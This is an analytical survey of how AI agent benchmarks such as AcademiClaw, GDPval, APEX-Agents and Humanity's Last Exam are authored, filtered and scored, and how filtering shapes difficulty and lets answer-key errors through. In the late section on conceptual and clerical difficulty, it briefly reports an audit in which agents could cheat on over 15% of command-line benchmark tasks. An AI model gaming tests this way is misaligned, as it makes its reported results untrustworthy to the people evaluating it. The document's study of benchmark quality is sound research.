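| Guessed from incomplete evidence | 24.8% |
| Gave an incomplete or off-target answer | 17.2% |
| Ran out of time or gave no answer | 9.5% |
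| Confused similar documents, people or works | 9.3% |
| Misunderstood the question | 5.3% |
| Made a calculation or rule error | 1.1% |

Kimi K2.5 had three attempts at each question and accounts for half of these responses, so the percentages partly reflect that one system's behavior. The total is also hard to reconcile with the four systems' pass rates, which imply about 1,250 failures. It is still plausible that these systems generally had more trouble finding and checking obscure sources than reasoning about them.

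Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the questions. In one law question, the model must name the crime in China's Criminal Code whose article number matches that of a particular provision in the Civil Code. Seed-1.8 Pro found the right article and gave the crime's current name. It scored zero because the answer key required the exact name used before a 2024 amendment, although the question did not specify the older version. The researchers count this as a failure to track changes in the law, but a lawyer would normally want the current law. Three rounds of review had not fixed the problem.

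Another question asks for the number of an archived memorandum in which the journalist John Scali reported on a meeting during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The answer key lists Document 64, which no system gave. Three of the four systems answered at least once with Document 80, a memorandum from Scali to the State Department's head of intelligence. According to the researchers, Document 80 concerns a later conversation. They may be right, but every system can fail a question because it is very hard or because its key is wrong, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

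### Errands and puzzles

Students wrote both AcademiClaw and QuestBench, but the benchmarks have little else in common. Many AcademiClaw tasks are things a student actually had to do, whereas QuestBench's questions were written to be difficult. One question is how often "il" appears in a chapter of *The Little Prince*, which probably no one needs to know. AcademiClaw agents produce programs, reports and web pages, which can earn partial credit in many ways. QuestBench systems usually have to supply a name, a number or a short list, and they can lose all credit for one wrong word.

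Only two models appear in both sets of results. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat MiniMax M2.7 by 6 points on AcademiClaw and by 15 on QuestBench. The change in the gap could easily be noise, because there were so few questions and the two models may have been given different ones. Even if it were real, it could come from the difference between coding and web research tasks, so it wouldn't be evidence about students as authors.

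### Was AcademiClaw the first?

Lu and colleagues describe AcademiClaw as the first agent benchmark entirely from students, but at least one earlier benchmark has a competing claim. *ScholarSearch* (2025) tests how well language models find academic information, and thanks contributors from many departments at Peking University. A dataset description from the university, apparently for the same benchmark, credits its 223 questions to undergraduate and graduate students. A model that searches the web is a simple kind of agent, so whether AcademiClaw was first depends on how narrowly "agent" is defined. It may well be the first benchmark for which students supplied whole working environments, with files and scoring programs.

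"Entirely" is also too strong, because some of the submitted material comes from olympiads and from assignments that course instructors wrote. The students chose these problems and turned them into tasks, but did not write them.

Students had been helping to build tests for language models long before this. For MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, undergraduates and graduate students collected questions from sources such as practice exams. Some AcademiClaw contributors also gathered other people's questions. It is less clear whether students wrote GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* lists GPQA's question writers as PhD students, while GPQA's creators call them domain experts, and someone in the fourth year of a doctorate could be both.

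### Was the difficulty natural?

Lu and colleagues' results show a useful spread of difficulty, with some tasks that every model passes, some that none does, and more than half in between. This spread comes from how the tasks were selected. The rules excluded anything that agents had handled easily, and reviewers then removed 28 submissions as trivial or badly posed. Lu and colleagues argue that the difficulty is "naturally calibrated" because students picked problems at what they saw as the limit of AI's ability, but a random sample of the same students' coursework would probably be much easier.

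All six models passed 12 tasks, although a student had reported trouble with each one, so a student's report that an agent failed is evidently only a rough guide to whether the next agent will. The students may have used weaker models, had an unlucky attempt, or wanted better work than a score of 75 requires. It's impossible to say which explanation is the main one without a record of which model each student tried and what went wrong.

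### What students add, and what editing removes

The clearest advantage of student authors is that they start with a problem and its files. A student who has spent a weekend on a broken lab exercise knows where it goes wrong. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on ordinary computer software, a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They studied unfamiliar fields through YouTube tutorials and official documentation, then drafted tasks based on online discussions, tutorials and their own work. Someone who learned accounting software last week can write a realistic task, but is less likely to know which parts of the job go wrong in practice.

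Students also bring knowledge that a small research team may lack. In one of AcademiClaw's 31 Chinese tasks, the agent must correct typing errors made with Shuangpin, a phonetic method for entering Mandarin. In another, it must turn classical poetry into modern song lyrics. QuestBench's law and history students knew which archives and wordings matter in their fields, although their answer keys were sometimes questionable.

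However, AcademiClaw's contributors were computer science students learning about language models, so they may have resembled benchmark developers more than most students do. Machine learning and software engineering make up 34 of the 80 tasks. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that drawing contributors from one university and one discipline limits the benchmark, and they hope to recruit more widely.

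Editing probably changed the scoring most, because reviewers found the most faults there and asked students to revise it. Five QuestBench contributors who reflected on the course had similar trouble, and several found that designing a good question could be harder than getting an answer. Experts also influenced the choice of subjects by cutting 18 submissions to keep the benchmark balanced. The underlying problems are more likely to have gone through review unchanged, but Lu and colleagues don't report how many of the 80 tasks changed, or by how much.

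The reviewers recorded no fault in the 18 submissions cut for balance, other than their subject. Running the same six models on these submissions would show whether the experts' choice of subjects made the benchmark harder or easier.

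## Benchmarks written by domain experts

AcademiClaw's contributors all came from one university course. A team that wants tasks from bankers, reporters or engineers has to find them, check that they know their jobs, and usually pay them. It also has to decide how much of each task the professionals will write. Some teams start from work a professional has already finished, while others have professionals invent a project for the test.

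### Tasks from finished work

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) to test models on work that matters to the American economy. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, chosen because they had the highest total wages within nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

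Each author turned a piece of real work into a request, attached any files the job needed, and supplied the finished product. About two thirds of the tasks come with at least one file. Models screened the 1,320 tasks for problems, and other professionals reviewed each one at least three times, with revisions between rounds.

GDPval scores a model by the share of comparisons in which graders rank its work at least as high as a human expert's. The graders are professionals from the same occupation as the expert. They receive the request, the files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including the expert's, and each comparison takes them over an hour. Because the expert's work sets the standard, a careless piece makes the task easier for every model. The comparison is only partly blind, since graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself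 by name.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) also started from finished work in *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley. They asked contributors to upload past projects that had taken them days or weeks. AI tools on the submission website help each contributor specify the request, input files, software, expected product and scoring method. Reviewers then accept the proposal or send it back. Engineers build the working environment, write the scoring code and try the task out, and a committee of experts makes a final check.

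In one manufacturing task, the agent must set up a simulation of molten plastic filling a mould, run it, and report values such as the injection pressure and the clamping force. The scoring code gives credit for each value within 1% of a hidden reference. Claude Opus 4.7 navigated the simulation software but scored only 0.476 out of 1, partly because it estimated some values instead of taking them from a completed run. Someone who had never used such software would struggle to write this task, or to know that an estimate cannot replace the simulation.

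The benchmark had 1,490 tasks in June 2026, of which 150 were public and 323 still needed a final check. Outside contributors submitted 960, and the team commissioned the other 530. Some tasks are variations on the same job with different input files, so there are fewer distinct ideas than tasks.

"Expert" has a broad meaning here. The contributors' affiliations include Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, but most are universities, and two are high schools. A university affiliation doesn't rule out practical expertise, since a biologist at a university practices biology. But some contributors were probably students, which makes the contrast with AcademiClaw less clear.

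### Tasks built around invented projects

For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert labour, recruited 256 investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers and had them act out projects before writing any tasks. In one project, experts played a consulting team helping a wellness company plan its expansion into foreign markets. Team members took roles such as partner or analyst, and another expert played the customer. Over five to ten days they sent emails, did research, and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides.

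This produced 33 "worlds" with an average of 166 files each. A real bank's deal files would usually be confidential, so acting out a deal is a sensible way to get realistically messy files. The experts then wrote 480 tasks in these worlds, 160 for each profession. In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio using a share price from a valuation model and earnings from a separate set of accounts. For each task, the experts also wrote a model answer and a rubric averaging about four criteria. An agent passes only if it meets every criterion.

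The experts could try their draft tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and make the tasks harder. Vidgen and colleagues ranked the same three models on the finished benchmark.

The team also had experts try to complete 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, a check that many benchmark builders skip. These experts had not worked on the tasks they attempted. They found minor problems with the request, rubric or other details in 10% of those 96 tasks, and the team then corrected similar problems elsewhere.

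*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the University of Washington, started from a survey in which more than 1,500 American workers had rated the duties of their own occupations by how much they would like AI to take them over. The team chose 35 occupations with high ratings and large total wages, and recruited people who work in them. Some came from Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and others from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, where the team required a job success rate above 90%.

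These experts sketched tasks, describing the scenario, the difficulties, the expected products and the standards those products should meet. AI tools helped expand each sketch into a full request with files and a rubric. In the harder half of the benchmark, about 52% of the files are real public records and the rest are synthetic. An AI agent then looked for inconsistencies, and annotators polished the instructions and removed weak criteria. Finally, the team ran several agents on each task and kept it only if the agents together satisfied more than 90% of its rubric. This left 130 tasks, 71% of the candidates.

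The last check removes rubrics that are impossible to satisfy, but it also removes tasks that current agents can't do. In this respect, JobBench did the opposite of AcademiClaw, which sought evidence that an agent had failed.

### How far scores have moved

Launch scores on these benchmarks went out of date quickly. When OpenAI published GDPval in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. By spring 2026, OpenAI had reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

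Scores on APEX-Agents have risen similarly. Gemini 3 Flash led with 24.0% in January 2026. In June, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Mercor's *APEX newsletter* now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%.

These figures come from more than one version of the test. In September, Mercor (2026) published results for a revised version, APEX-Agents 1.1, in which agents do better if they look for clarifying information. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) uses its own harness at default reasoning effort, whereas models on Mercor's leaderboard run at maximum effort, and the paper warns against comparing the two sets of results directly.

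Sun and colleagues' scores for Agents' Last Exam date from June 2026, when GPT-5.5 in Codex did best, passing 24.0% of the public tasks. No agent passed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest of the paper's three tiers. The tiers partly reflect how agents performed, so they aren't an independent expert judgment of difficulty. OpenAI has since used the benchmark to promote GPT-6 Astra's computer skills, as the software vendor Vellum notes. Current agents probably do much better. JobBench's launch scores from May, when Claude Opus 4.7 led with 45.9%, are probably out of date too.

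More recent GDPval results come from Mercor, which wrote additional tasks in the same style and kept them private.

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

Every model scores lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, and Fable 5 moves from last to first. The private tasks may be harder, or some models may have benefited from exposure to the public ones. Two sets of tasks modelled on the same benchmark can rank the same models quite differently.

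### The case for experts, and the objections

The argument for expert authors is that professionals know which work matters, what a good result looks like, and which mistakes are serious. All three claims are plausible, but none is true of every expert, and a benchmark's tasks and scoring can leave out much of what the experts know.

Knowing which work matters comes partly from experience. A lawyer knows that reviewing contracts takes up more of the week than appearing in court. But one lawyer's week may be unusual, and a benchmark with only a few tasks per occupation can't average out many odd choices. GDPval's public set has five tasks per occupation. Reviewers gave the full set an average of 4.43 out of 5 for how well the tasks represent the occupation, though at least one task got a 1. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks from ByteDance, limits this risk by accepting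 at most three tasks from each expert. APEX-Agents is more exposed because about 15 tasks share each invented project. If a team's idea of a merger is odd, that affects all the tasks in that project.

Having experts write the tasks also doesn't settle which work matters. GDPval chose occupations by wages, while JobBench gave weight to what workers want to hand over to AI. For reporters, Li and colleagues contrast a GDPval task, editing a story from a prepared packet of sources, with a JobBench task, checking water-quality records across several years. They argue that the second is closer to what reporters want help with. Both are real parts of the job, and the choice between them came largely from the benchmarks' designers.

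Professionals are less reliable at estimating how long work takes. Vidgen and colleagues timed the experts who redid the 96 tasks and found that they took 1.37 hours on average. The estimates for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours, which is 24% too high. (The paper reports 33% because it uses the average estimate for the whole benchmark.) The median estimate for GDPval's public tasks is 5 hours in OpenAI's data and 2.34 hours in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026). Claims that agents can do "a day's work" should probably rest on timed attempts rather than estimates.

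Experts do not always agree on which result is better. On GDPval, two experts judging the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI also showed other experts in the occupation tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human, and they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings. Some of this is legitimate disagreement about style or emphasis, but it makes a single expert's idea of a good answer a noisy standard, and a noisier one if that expert also wrote the rubric alone.

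Experts from freelance platforms may vary more. A high success rate on Upwork shows that clients were satisfied, not that the work met professional standards. OpenAI's interviews and background checks look like a stronger filter, but nobody seems to have given both groups the same task-writing job, so it's unclear how much the extra screening improves the tasks.

The claim about serious mistakes is among the best supported. Experts rated the severity of GPT-5's failures on GDPval, and most often called the work acceptable but worse than the human's. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A benchmark developer without domain expertise could easily miss such errors, or treat a minor flaw like an ugly slide as serious.

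However, the headline score often doesn't reflect what experts know about how serious each error is. GDPval's win rate counts a catastrophic answer and a slightly dull one as the same loss. In APEX-Agents, missing any criterion fails the task, whether the omission would embarrass a client or cost them millions. JobBench and Xpertbench do give criteria different weights, so their scores can reflect more of what experts know.

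### What gets cut to make a task scorable

A more serious problem is that some important work never becomes a task. For example, Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", because there is no objective way to check the result, but would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Reproducing a game is still difficult, but it leaves out the design work that a game designer is paid for.

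APEX-Agents allows a more precise comparison between tasks and real work, because Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 professionals about how they spend their time. Preparing and giving presentations takes 11.9% of bankers' core working time and 15.1% of consultants', but at most six of the 320 banking and consulting tasks, or under 2%, require a presentation file. Research takes 13.6% of bankers' core time but accounts for only three of the 160 banking tasks. The match is better for legal research, which takes about 25% of lawyers' core time and makes up 29% of the legal tasks. Of all 480 tasks, 422 require only a written message.

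*BankerToolBench* (2026), a rival investment banking benchmark, makes a similar criticism. It points out that the banking tasks in APEX-Agents take people only 1.36 hours on average and usually have fewer than three criteria, and that GDPval's finance tasks leave out steps such as gathering context and making judgment calls. Criticism from a rival may be biased, but the figures match those in Vidgen and colleagues' paper.

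Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval excludes work that depends on conversations, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. They also found that GPT-5 did worse on shorter requests, 42% as long as the originals, that left out details such as where to find the data. An expert who gives complete instructions in a benchmark task may therefore create an easier task than a colleague would get at work.

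### When a model drafts the expert's task

AI assistance makes it harder to say whose knowledge a task contains. JobBench's experts supplied the sketches, but AI tools helped write the requests, files and rubrics. For *Xpertbench*, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first draft of each rubric, using the expert's reference answer, and experts then revised it. An expert is likely to correct a false criterion, but it's much harder to notice a missing one, which is where experience should help most.

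Experts can write tasks and rubrics without AI drafts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes its 120 five-stage tasks and all 16,125 scoring criteria as human-authored. More than 50 experts took part, which works out to roughly 300 criteria each. That workload explains the appeal of AI drafts. To measure how the drafts affect scores, a team could have experts write some rubrics from scratch and revise AI drafts for others, then score the same answers with both kinds.

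### Experts against developers

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks written by developers. It passes 23.3% of the expert-written tasks in Agents' Last Exam that agents can attempt without a graphical display.

The gap can't be attributed to authorship alone, because the tasks in Agents' Last Exam are also longer, cover different subjects, and require full marks to pass. In the easiest tier of this part, the same agent passes 37.2% of tasks but has an average score of 68.3, so it often does most of the work and still fails. Scores can also differ widely between benchmarks written by experts. GPT-5.4 scores 83.0% on GDPval and 38.9% on JobBench, and their different scoring methods alone could account for much of that difference.

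Rankings are a little more informative, especially when the harness is the same. Three models have run in the OpenClaw harness on AcademiClaw, JobBench and Agents' Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcademiClaw (students), pass rate | 55.0% | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| JobBench (experts), average score | 36.6% | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Agents' Last Exam (experts), pass rate | 14.1% | 9.9% | 20.5% |

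Sonnet leads GPT-5.4 by 12.5 points on the student-written tasks and trails it by 10.6 points on Agents' Last Exam. This swing of about 23 points has a standard error of at most 9, so it probably isn't just chance in which tasks each benchmark included. It looks like an interaction between agent and benchmark that would matter to someone choosing an agent.

But results also differ between the two expert-written benchmarks. Opus leads GPT-5.4 on JobBench and trails it on Agents' Last Exam, where about a third of the public tasks centre on graphical software. The harness also has a large effect. GPT-5.4 passes 20.5% of Agents' Last Exam tasks in OpenClaw and only 7.2% in Codex. With differences this large among expert-written tests, there is no good reason to attribute Sonnet's fall to the change from student-written to expert-written tasks.

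Models can rank differently on tasks written by different groups of experts, even within one benchmark. At the launch of APEX-Agents, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost tied overall, at 18.3% and 18.4%, but GPT-5 was 8.5 points ahead on the bankers' tasks and 8.6 points behind on the lawyers' tasks. More recently, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists GPT-6 Astra first in consulting and Claude Fable 5.1 first in investment banking.

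The format an author asks for can have a similar effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on GDPval's plain-text tasks, compared with 22% for GPT-5. Claude's win rate was 48% on slide presentations, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that it led on every format except plain text. Formats vary by occupation, so format may not be the whole cause. Still, a different model could have come first if the benchmark had included more lawyers' memos and fewer consultants' slides.

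None of these four benchmarks includes a matched set of tasks written by people outside the professions, so they can't isolate the effect of expertise. OpenAI could run a matched comparison fairly easily by having its engineers write tasks for the same occupations and putting those tasks through GDPval's existing reviews.

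## Difficulty: the effect of the author and the effect of selection

At launch, the best model passed 55% of AcademiClaw's student-written tasks and 24% of the expert-written tasks in APEX-Agents. Both groups had models to test their tasks on, and choosing tasks because a model fails them lowers scores no matter who wrote the tasks. A low score alone is therefore weak evidence that students or experts write harder tasks than benchmark developers do, though perhaps they do.

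### How a filter lowers scores

Suppose a team collects 1,000 candidate tasks. Fifty are broken, for instance because the answer key is wrong, and every agent fails them. The other 950 are sound, and one agent has an 80% chance of passing each of them. Its expected score on the whole pool is 76%.

The team runs this agent once on every candidate and keeps only the tasks it fails. That leaves all 50 broken tasks and about 190 sound ones, so 21% of the 240 remaining tasks are broken. If the same agent tries again, it should still pass 80% of the sound tasks, which is 152 out of 240, or about 63%. The score has fallen by 13 points, although the authors are the same and no task has been reworded.

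Requiring more failures makes the problem worse.

| Failures required | Tasks kept | Share broken | Same agent's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% | 76% |
| One | 240 | 21% | 63% |
| Two out of two | 88 | 57% | 35% |
| Three out of three | 58 | 87% | 11% |

Careful review can reverse this. If reviewers caught 40 of the 50 broken tasks after the first round, 200 tasks would remain, 5% of them broken, and the agent's expected score would be 76% again.

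The sound tasks in this example are all equally hard. Real tasks vary, so a filter also picks out ones that are hard for good reasons. Let m be the agent's average chance of passing a candidate task, and s the standard deviation of that chance across candidates. On the tasks it failed once, its expected score at the next attempt is

m − s² / (1 − m)

In the example, m is 0.76 and s² is 0.0304, which gives 0.63 as before. Under the formula, the drop is larger when tasks differ more in difficulty.

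Now take a second agent that is equally good on average and whose chances vary by the same amount. Its expected score on the first agent's failures is

m − r × s² / (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between the two agents' chances across tasks. Suppose both pass half of the candidates, s is 0.35 and r is 0.7. The agent that did the filtering drops to about 26%, and the other to about 33%. Filtering has produced a level shift, because both scores fell, and also an interaction, because two equally good agents are now seven points apart.

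### An early test with 18 models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured both effects on the language models of the time. It used four sets of questions: MNLI and SNLI, in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that test common sense. Phang and colleagues used each of eighteen models in turn as the filter, or "adversary", and then scored all eighteen on the questions that remained.

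Their filter, an algorithm called AFLite, works in rounds. After some training on the task, the adversary turns each question into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a different random sample of questions, then predict the answers from those numbers. If enough of them get a question right, the algorithm removes it as too easy. Because this requires many classifiers to agree, it depends less on luck than filtering by a single failed attempt by an agent.

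Filtering with stronger adversaries generally left harder questions. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it. Filtering lowered the adversary's own score most. When the filter used the same underlying model as the one being tested, nearly every model fell in the rankings, usually by several places, and none rose.

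The ranking of the other models also changed with the adversary. Some of this was probably noise, because with the strongest adversaries all the scores on MNLI and SNLI fell in a narrow range, where a few questions can move a model several places.

Phang and colleagues also found that filtering with strong adversary models disproportionately kept MNLI and SNLI questions whose five human labellers disagreed on the answer. Such questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the filter keeps all three kinds.

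The study also covered questions that people had written to fool a model, which is closer to what AcademiClaw's students did. In the later rounds of one such set, ANLI, the model they were trying to fool was RoBERTa-Large. Most models did no better than guessing on these questions, and RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than guessing. This evidence is limited because the study tested only two of the models that question writers had tried to fool. All the models tested were also very small by current standards and had no tools, so the effects may differ in size for agents.

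Lu and colleagues cite Dynabench, a 2021 platform for writing test examples with a model in the loop, as the inspiration for how they collected AcademiClaw's tasks. Dynabench's writers find out immediately whether the model got their example wrong, and they have an incentive to make it fail. The platform was meant to run continuously, so that newer models could replace older ones. AcademiClaw also looked for problems that defeat a model, but it collected one batch and let each student choose the model.

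### AcademiClaw's filter

Of the agents the students used, Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models and Codex runs OpenAI's, while Cursor offers a choice. The filter therefore probably lowered the scores of Claude and GPT-5.4 more than those of Gemini, Qwen or MiniMax. If so, AcademiClaw probably understates the two Claude models' lead. Correcting for this would require knowing which model each student used.

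Before Lu and colleagues ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewers also ran it on every accepted task to confirm that the scoring worked and to catch trivial solutions. They didn't discard every task it passed, since it later passed 44 of the 80. The check therefore probably had little effect on its score, if any, but the team could have avoided this risk by using a model that it didn't plan to rank.

Lu and colleagues' published scores show that many of the tasks weren't hard for the six models they tested. On 28 of the 80 tasks, the models' average score is above the pass mark of 75. The models passed 146 of their 168 attempts at these 28 tasks (87%), compared with 23% of their attempts at the other 52.

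Bad luck partly explains how tasks this easy got through a filter for difficulty. On what appears to be a stock-trading exercise, five models scored 98 or more and Sonnet scored 60, so a student who had tried only Sonnet would have thought the task was hard. But luck is unlikely to explain all 28 tasks. If the students' agents had also passed such tasks 87% of the time, the students would have had to try about 210 of them to collect 28 failures.

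The entry rule was also loose, since the agent didn't have to fail outright. A student who got good work out of Claude Code after ten corrections could still submit the problem. The student then had to write a complete request that specified what the agent should produce, and reviewers checked that it was clear. The benchmark's agents may therefore have received in one message much of what the student had originally explained in ten, which would have removed some of the difficulty that qualified the task for the benchmark.

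All six models scored exactly 25 on a web-application debugging task and 70 on a task about merging machine-learning models. Lu and colleagues interpret the shared 25 as a systematic gap in the models' abilities. It could also mean that the scoring program withholds the same points from every model. A filter that selects tasks because models fail them would keep the task in either case.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

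*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a much stricter filter. Its 2,500 difficult academic questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The exam tests question answering rather than agents, but several teams have checked it for errors, and their checks give some idea of how many broken questions get through the filter.

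The contributors competed for prizes from a $500,000 pool. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted each question before it could go to human reviewers, and two more models attempted it if it had no images. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model answered it correctly. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed.

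A question with a wrong answer key easily passes such a filter, because a model's correct answer is counted as a failure. Reviewers were not well placed to catch these errors, because many questions were highly specialised and Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if this would take more than five minutes.

The models used as filters still scored above zero on the finished exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to models' answers varying between attempts. Grok 2, which was not used as a filter, scored 3.0%, so the questions were hard for at least one other model of that generation.

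Estimates of the share of faulty questions run from about 15% to 30%. Andrew White of the research organisation FutureHouse gave the highest in July 2025, when he estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues had several experts review a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, let the original authors respond, and found disagreement on about 18%. Counting every question with at least one dissenting reviewer would have raised that figure to 25%, so part of the gap between the two estimates comes from the counting method. Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam as a whole. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that the reference answers to 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions were incorrect or physically impossible.

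*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 as they were, revising 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the explanation of an answer, which doesn't affect scores. The paper's results imply that about 26% of the text-only questions had a change that does affect scores, since GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on those questions and 10 points on the text-only exam as a whole. Most of the other models' results imply a similar share.

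| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Once corrected, the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed were easier than the rest. GPT-5.2 got 52.5% of them right, compared with about 40% of the others. This fits the idea that filtering selects for errors. A sound question got into the exam only if it was hard, but one with a wrong answer key could get in even if it was fairly easy. However, Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair errors, which may have biased the corrected answers towards those models tend to give.

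The corrections raised the scores of all seven models with published scores by broadly similar amounts, between 8 and 12 points on the whole exam, and left their order unchanged except for breaking one tie. None of the seven was used to filter questions, so these results don't show how much the filtering models lost relative to others.

None of these estimates shows how many errors are due to the filter, because nobody has published an error rate for the questions that the models answered correctly. Phan and colleagues have since removed some errors after inviting the public to report them. They also hired students from leading American universities to check a sample of the experts' questions by solving them in full, whereas AcademiClaw used experts to check students' work.

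### Conceptual and clerical difficulty

A task can be sound and still be hard for an uninteresting reason. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) draws on experience writing and reviewing Terminal-Bench tasks to distinguish conceptual difficulty from "clerical" difficulty. A task is conceptually difficult if the agent has trouble finding an approach or working out why its first attempt failed. In a clerically difficult task, the agent may solve the problem but fail because it wrote a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number.

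One of Bercovich's own tasks asks an agent to install Windows XP on a virtual machine. The request is short, but the installer normally pauses until someone answers its questions by clicking. To avoid this, the agent must build a new installation disc that includes a file with all the answers. The installation takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the agent must recognise when it has finished and then restart the machine without the disc. The task is not in the official benchmark because it took too long to run.

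Bercovich thinks that making a task longer is a poor substitute for this kind of difficulty, as is limiting the computer's memory without telling the agent, or expecting the agent to know something that only the author knows. Bercovich advises running an agent on a task about five times and reading what it did, to see whether the failures have a common cause and whether that cause is fair. In one case, GPT-5 opened the text editor nano, couldn't operate it and got stuck. That is a real weakness, but probably not the one the task's author meant to test.

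Filtering by failure treats all these cases alike. It also keeps tasks whose tests are so strict that they reject good work, because the agent used as a filter fails them. It does remove tasks on which that agent cheats successfully. Bercovich cites an audit of five public command-line benchmarks in which agents could cheat on more than 15% of the tasks.

It isn't clear whether students, experts or developers write the most clerical difficulty into their tasks. Bercovich thinks the best tasks come from problems that somebody actually had to solve, which favours AcademiClaw. But its students had to write programs to mark the results, and a format that suits a marking program gives agents more chances to make trivial mistakes. Lu and colleagues give a full breakdown for one task, a black-hole visualisation that all six models failed. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 29 points, including 2 for the files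 it delivered and 15 because its images didn't look enough like the reference images. That failure was mostly not clerical, but one task is weak evidence about the other 79.

### Is undergraduate work too easy?

Under the rules for Terminal-Bench 3, which Bercovich quotes, a task is too easy if an average undergraduate could solve it in less than a few days. The rules also describe course projects, such as simple compilers and operating systems, as unlikely to qualify.

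AcademiClaw's results only partly support this. All six models passed its operating-systems task that asks for a new feature and a report, scoring between 76 and 83. They all failed its other operating-systems task, a debugging exercise, with no score above 68. Some of the 23 tasks that every model failed, such as problems from chemistry and linguistics olympiads, are beyond an average undergraduate, so the rule wouldn't exclude them. But others appear to be ordinary exercises, like speeding up a standard shortest-path algorithm.

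These results don't show that the rule is wrong, because a rule for authors has to work for typical coursework, not just for problems that passed a filter. Failing a task also doesn't always mean that the task was hard. All six models scored between 66 and 69 on the shortest-route exercise, which suggests that they did most of the work and lost similar points.

Human effort is an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for an agent. Bercovich points out that a model can compare a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, while an interactive menu that is easy for people can stop an agent completely. This is a reason to test tasks on models as well as ask people how hard they are, and Terminal-Bench's reviewers do both. Bercovich expects contributors to say which models they tried and to show interesting failures from capable ones. Terminal-Bench's developers therefore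 also favor tasks that models fail, so a comparison of their benchmark with AcademiClaw reflects differences in how tasks were selected as well as in who wrote them.

### How well can authors aim?

If authors could predict how hard a task would be for a given model, they would have less need for filters. *AutoDataBench* tests whether language models can make this prediction. Five agents each wrote two new tasks based on each of 24 existing ones, drawn from Terminal-Bench, a related science benchmark, and a set of office workflows. The tasks were written for one target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a task counted as suitably difficult if that model solved it in one to four of six attempts.

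The authors could read records of the target's six attempts at the original task and run the target on their drafts. Even so, with 45 minutes per task, only 14.6% to 25.0% of their tasks were suitably difficult. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writing for itself, had the highest rate, but more than half of its 12 suitable tasks failed other checks. According to the paper, staying close to the original is the easiest way to get a similar pass rate, but the checks reject tasks that merely restate the original.

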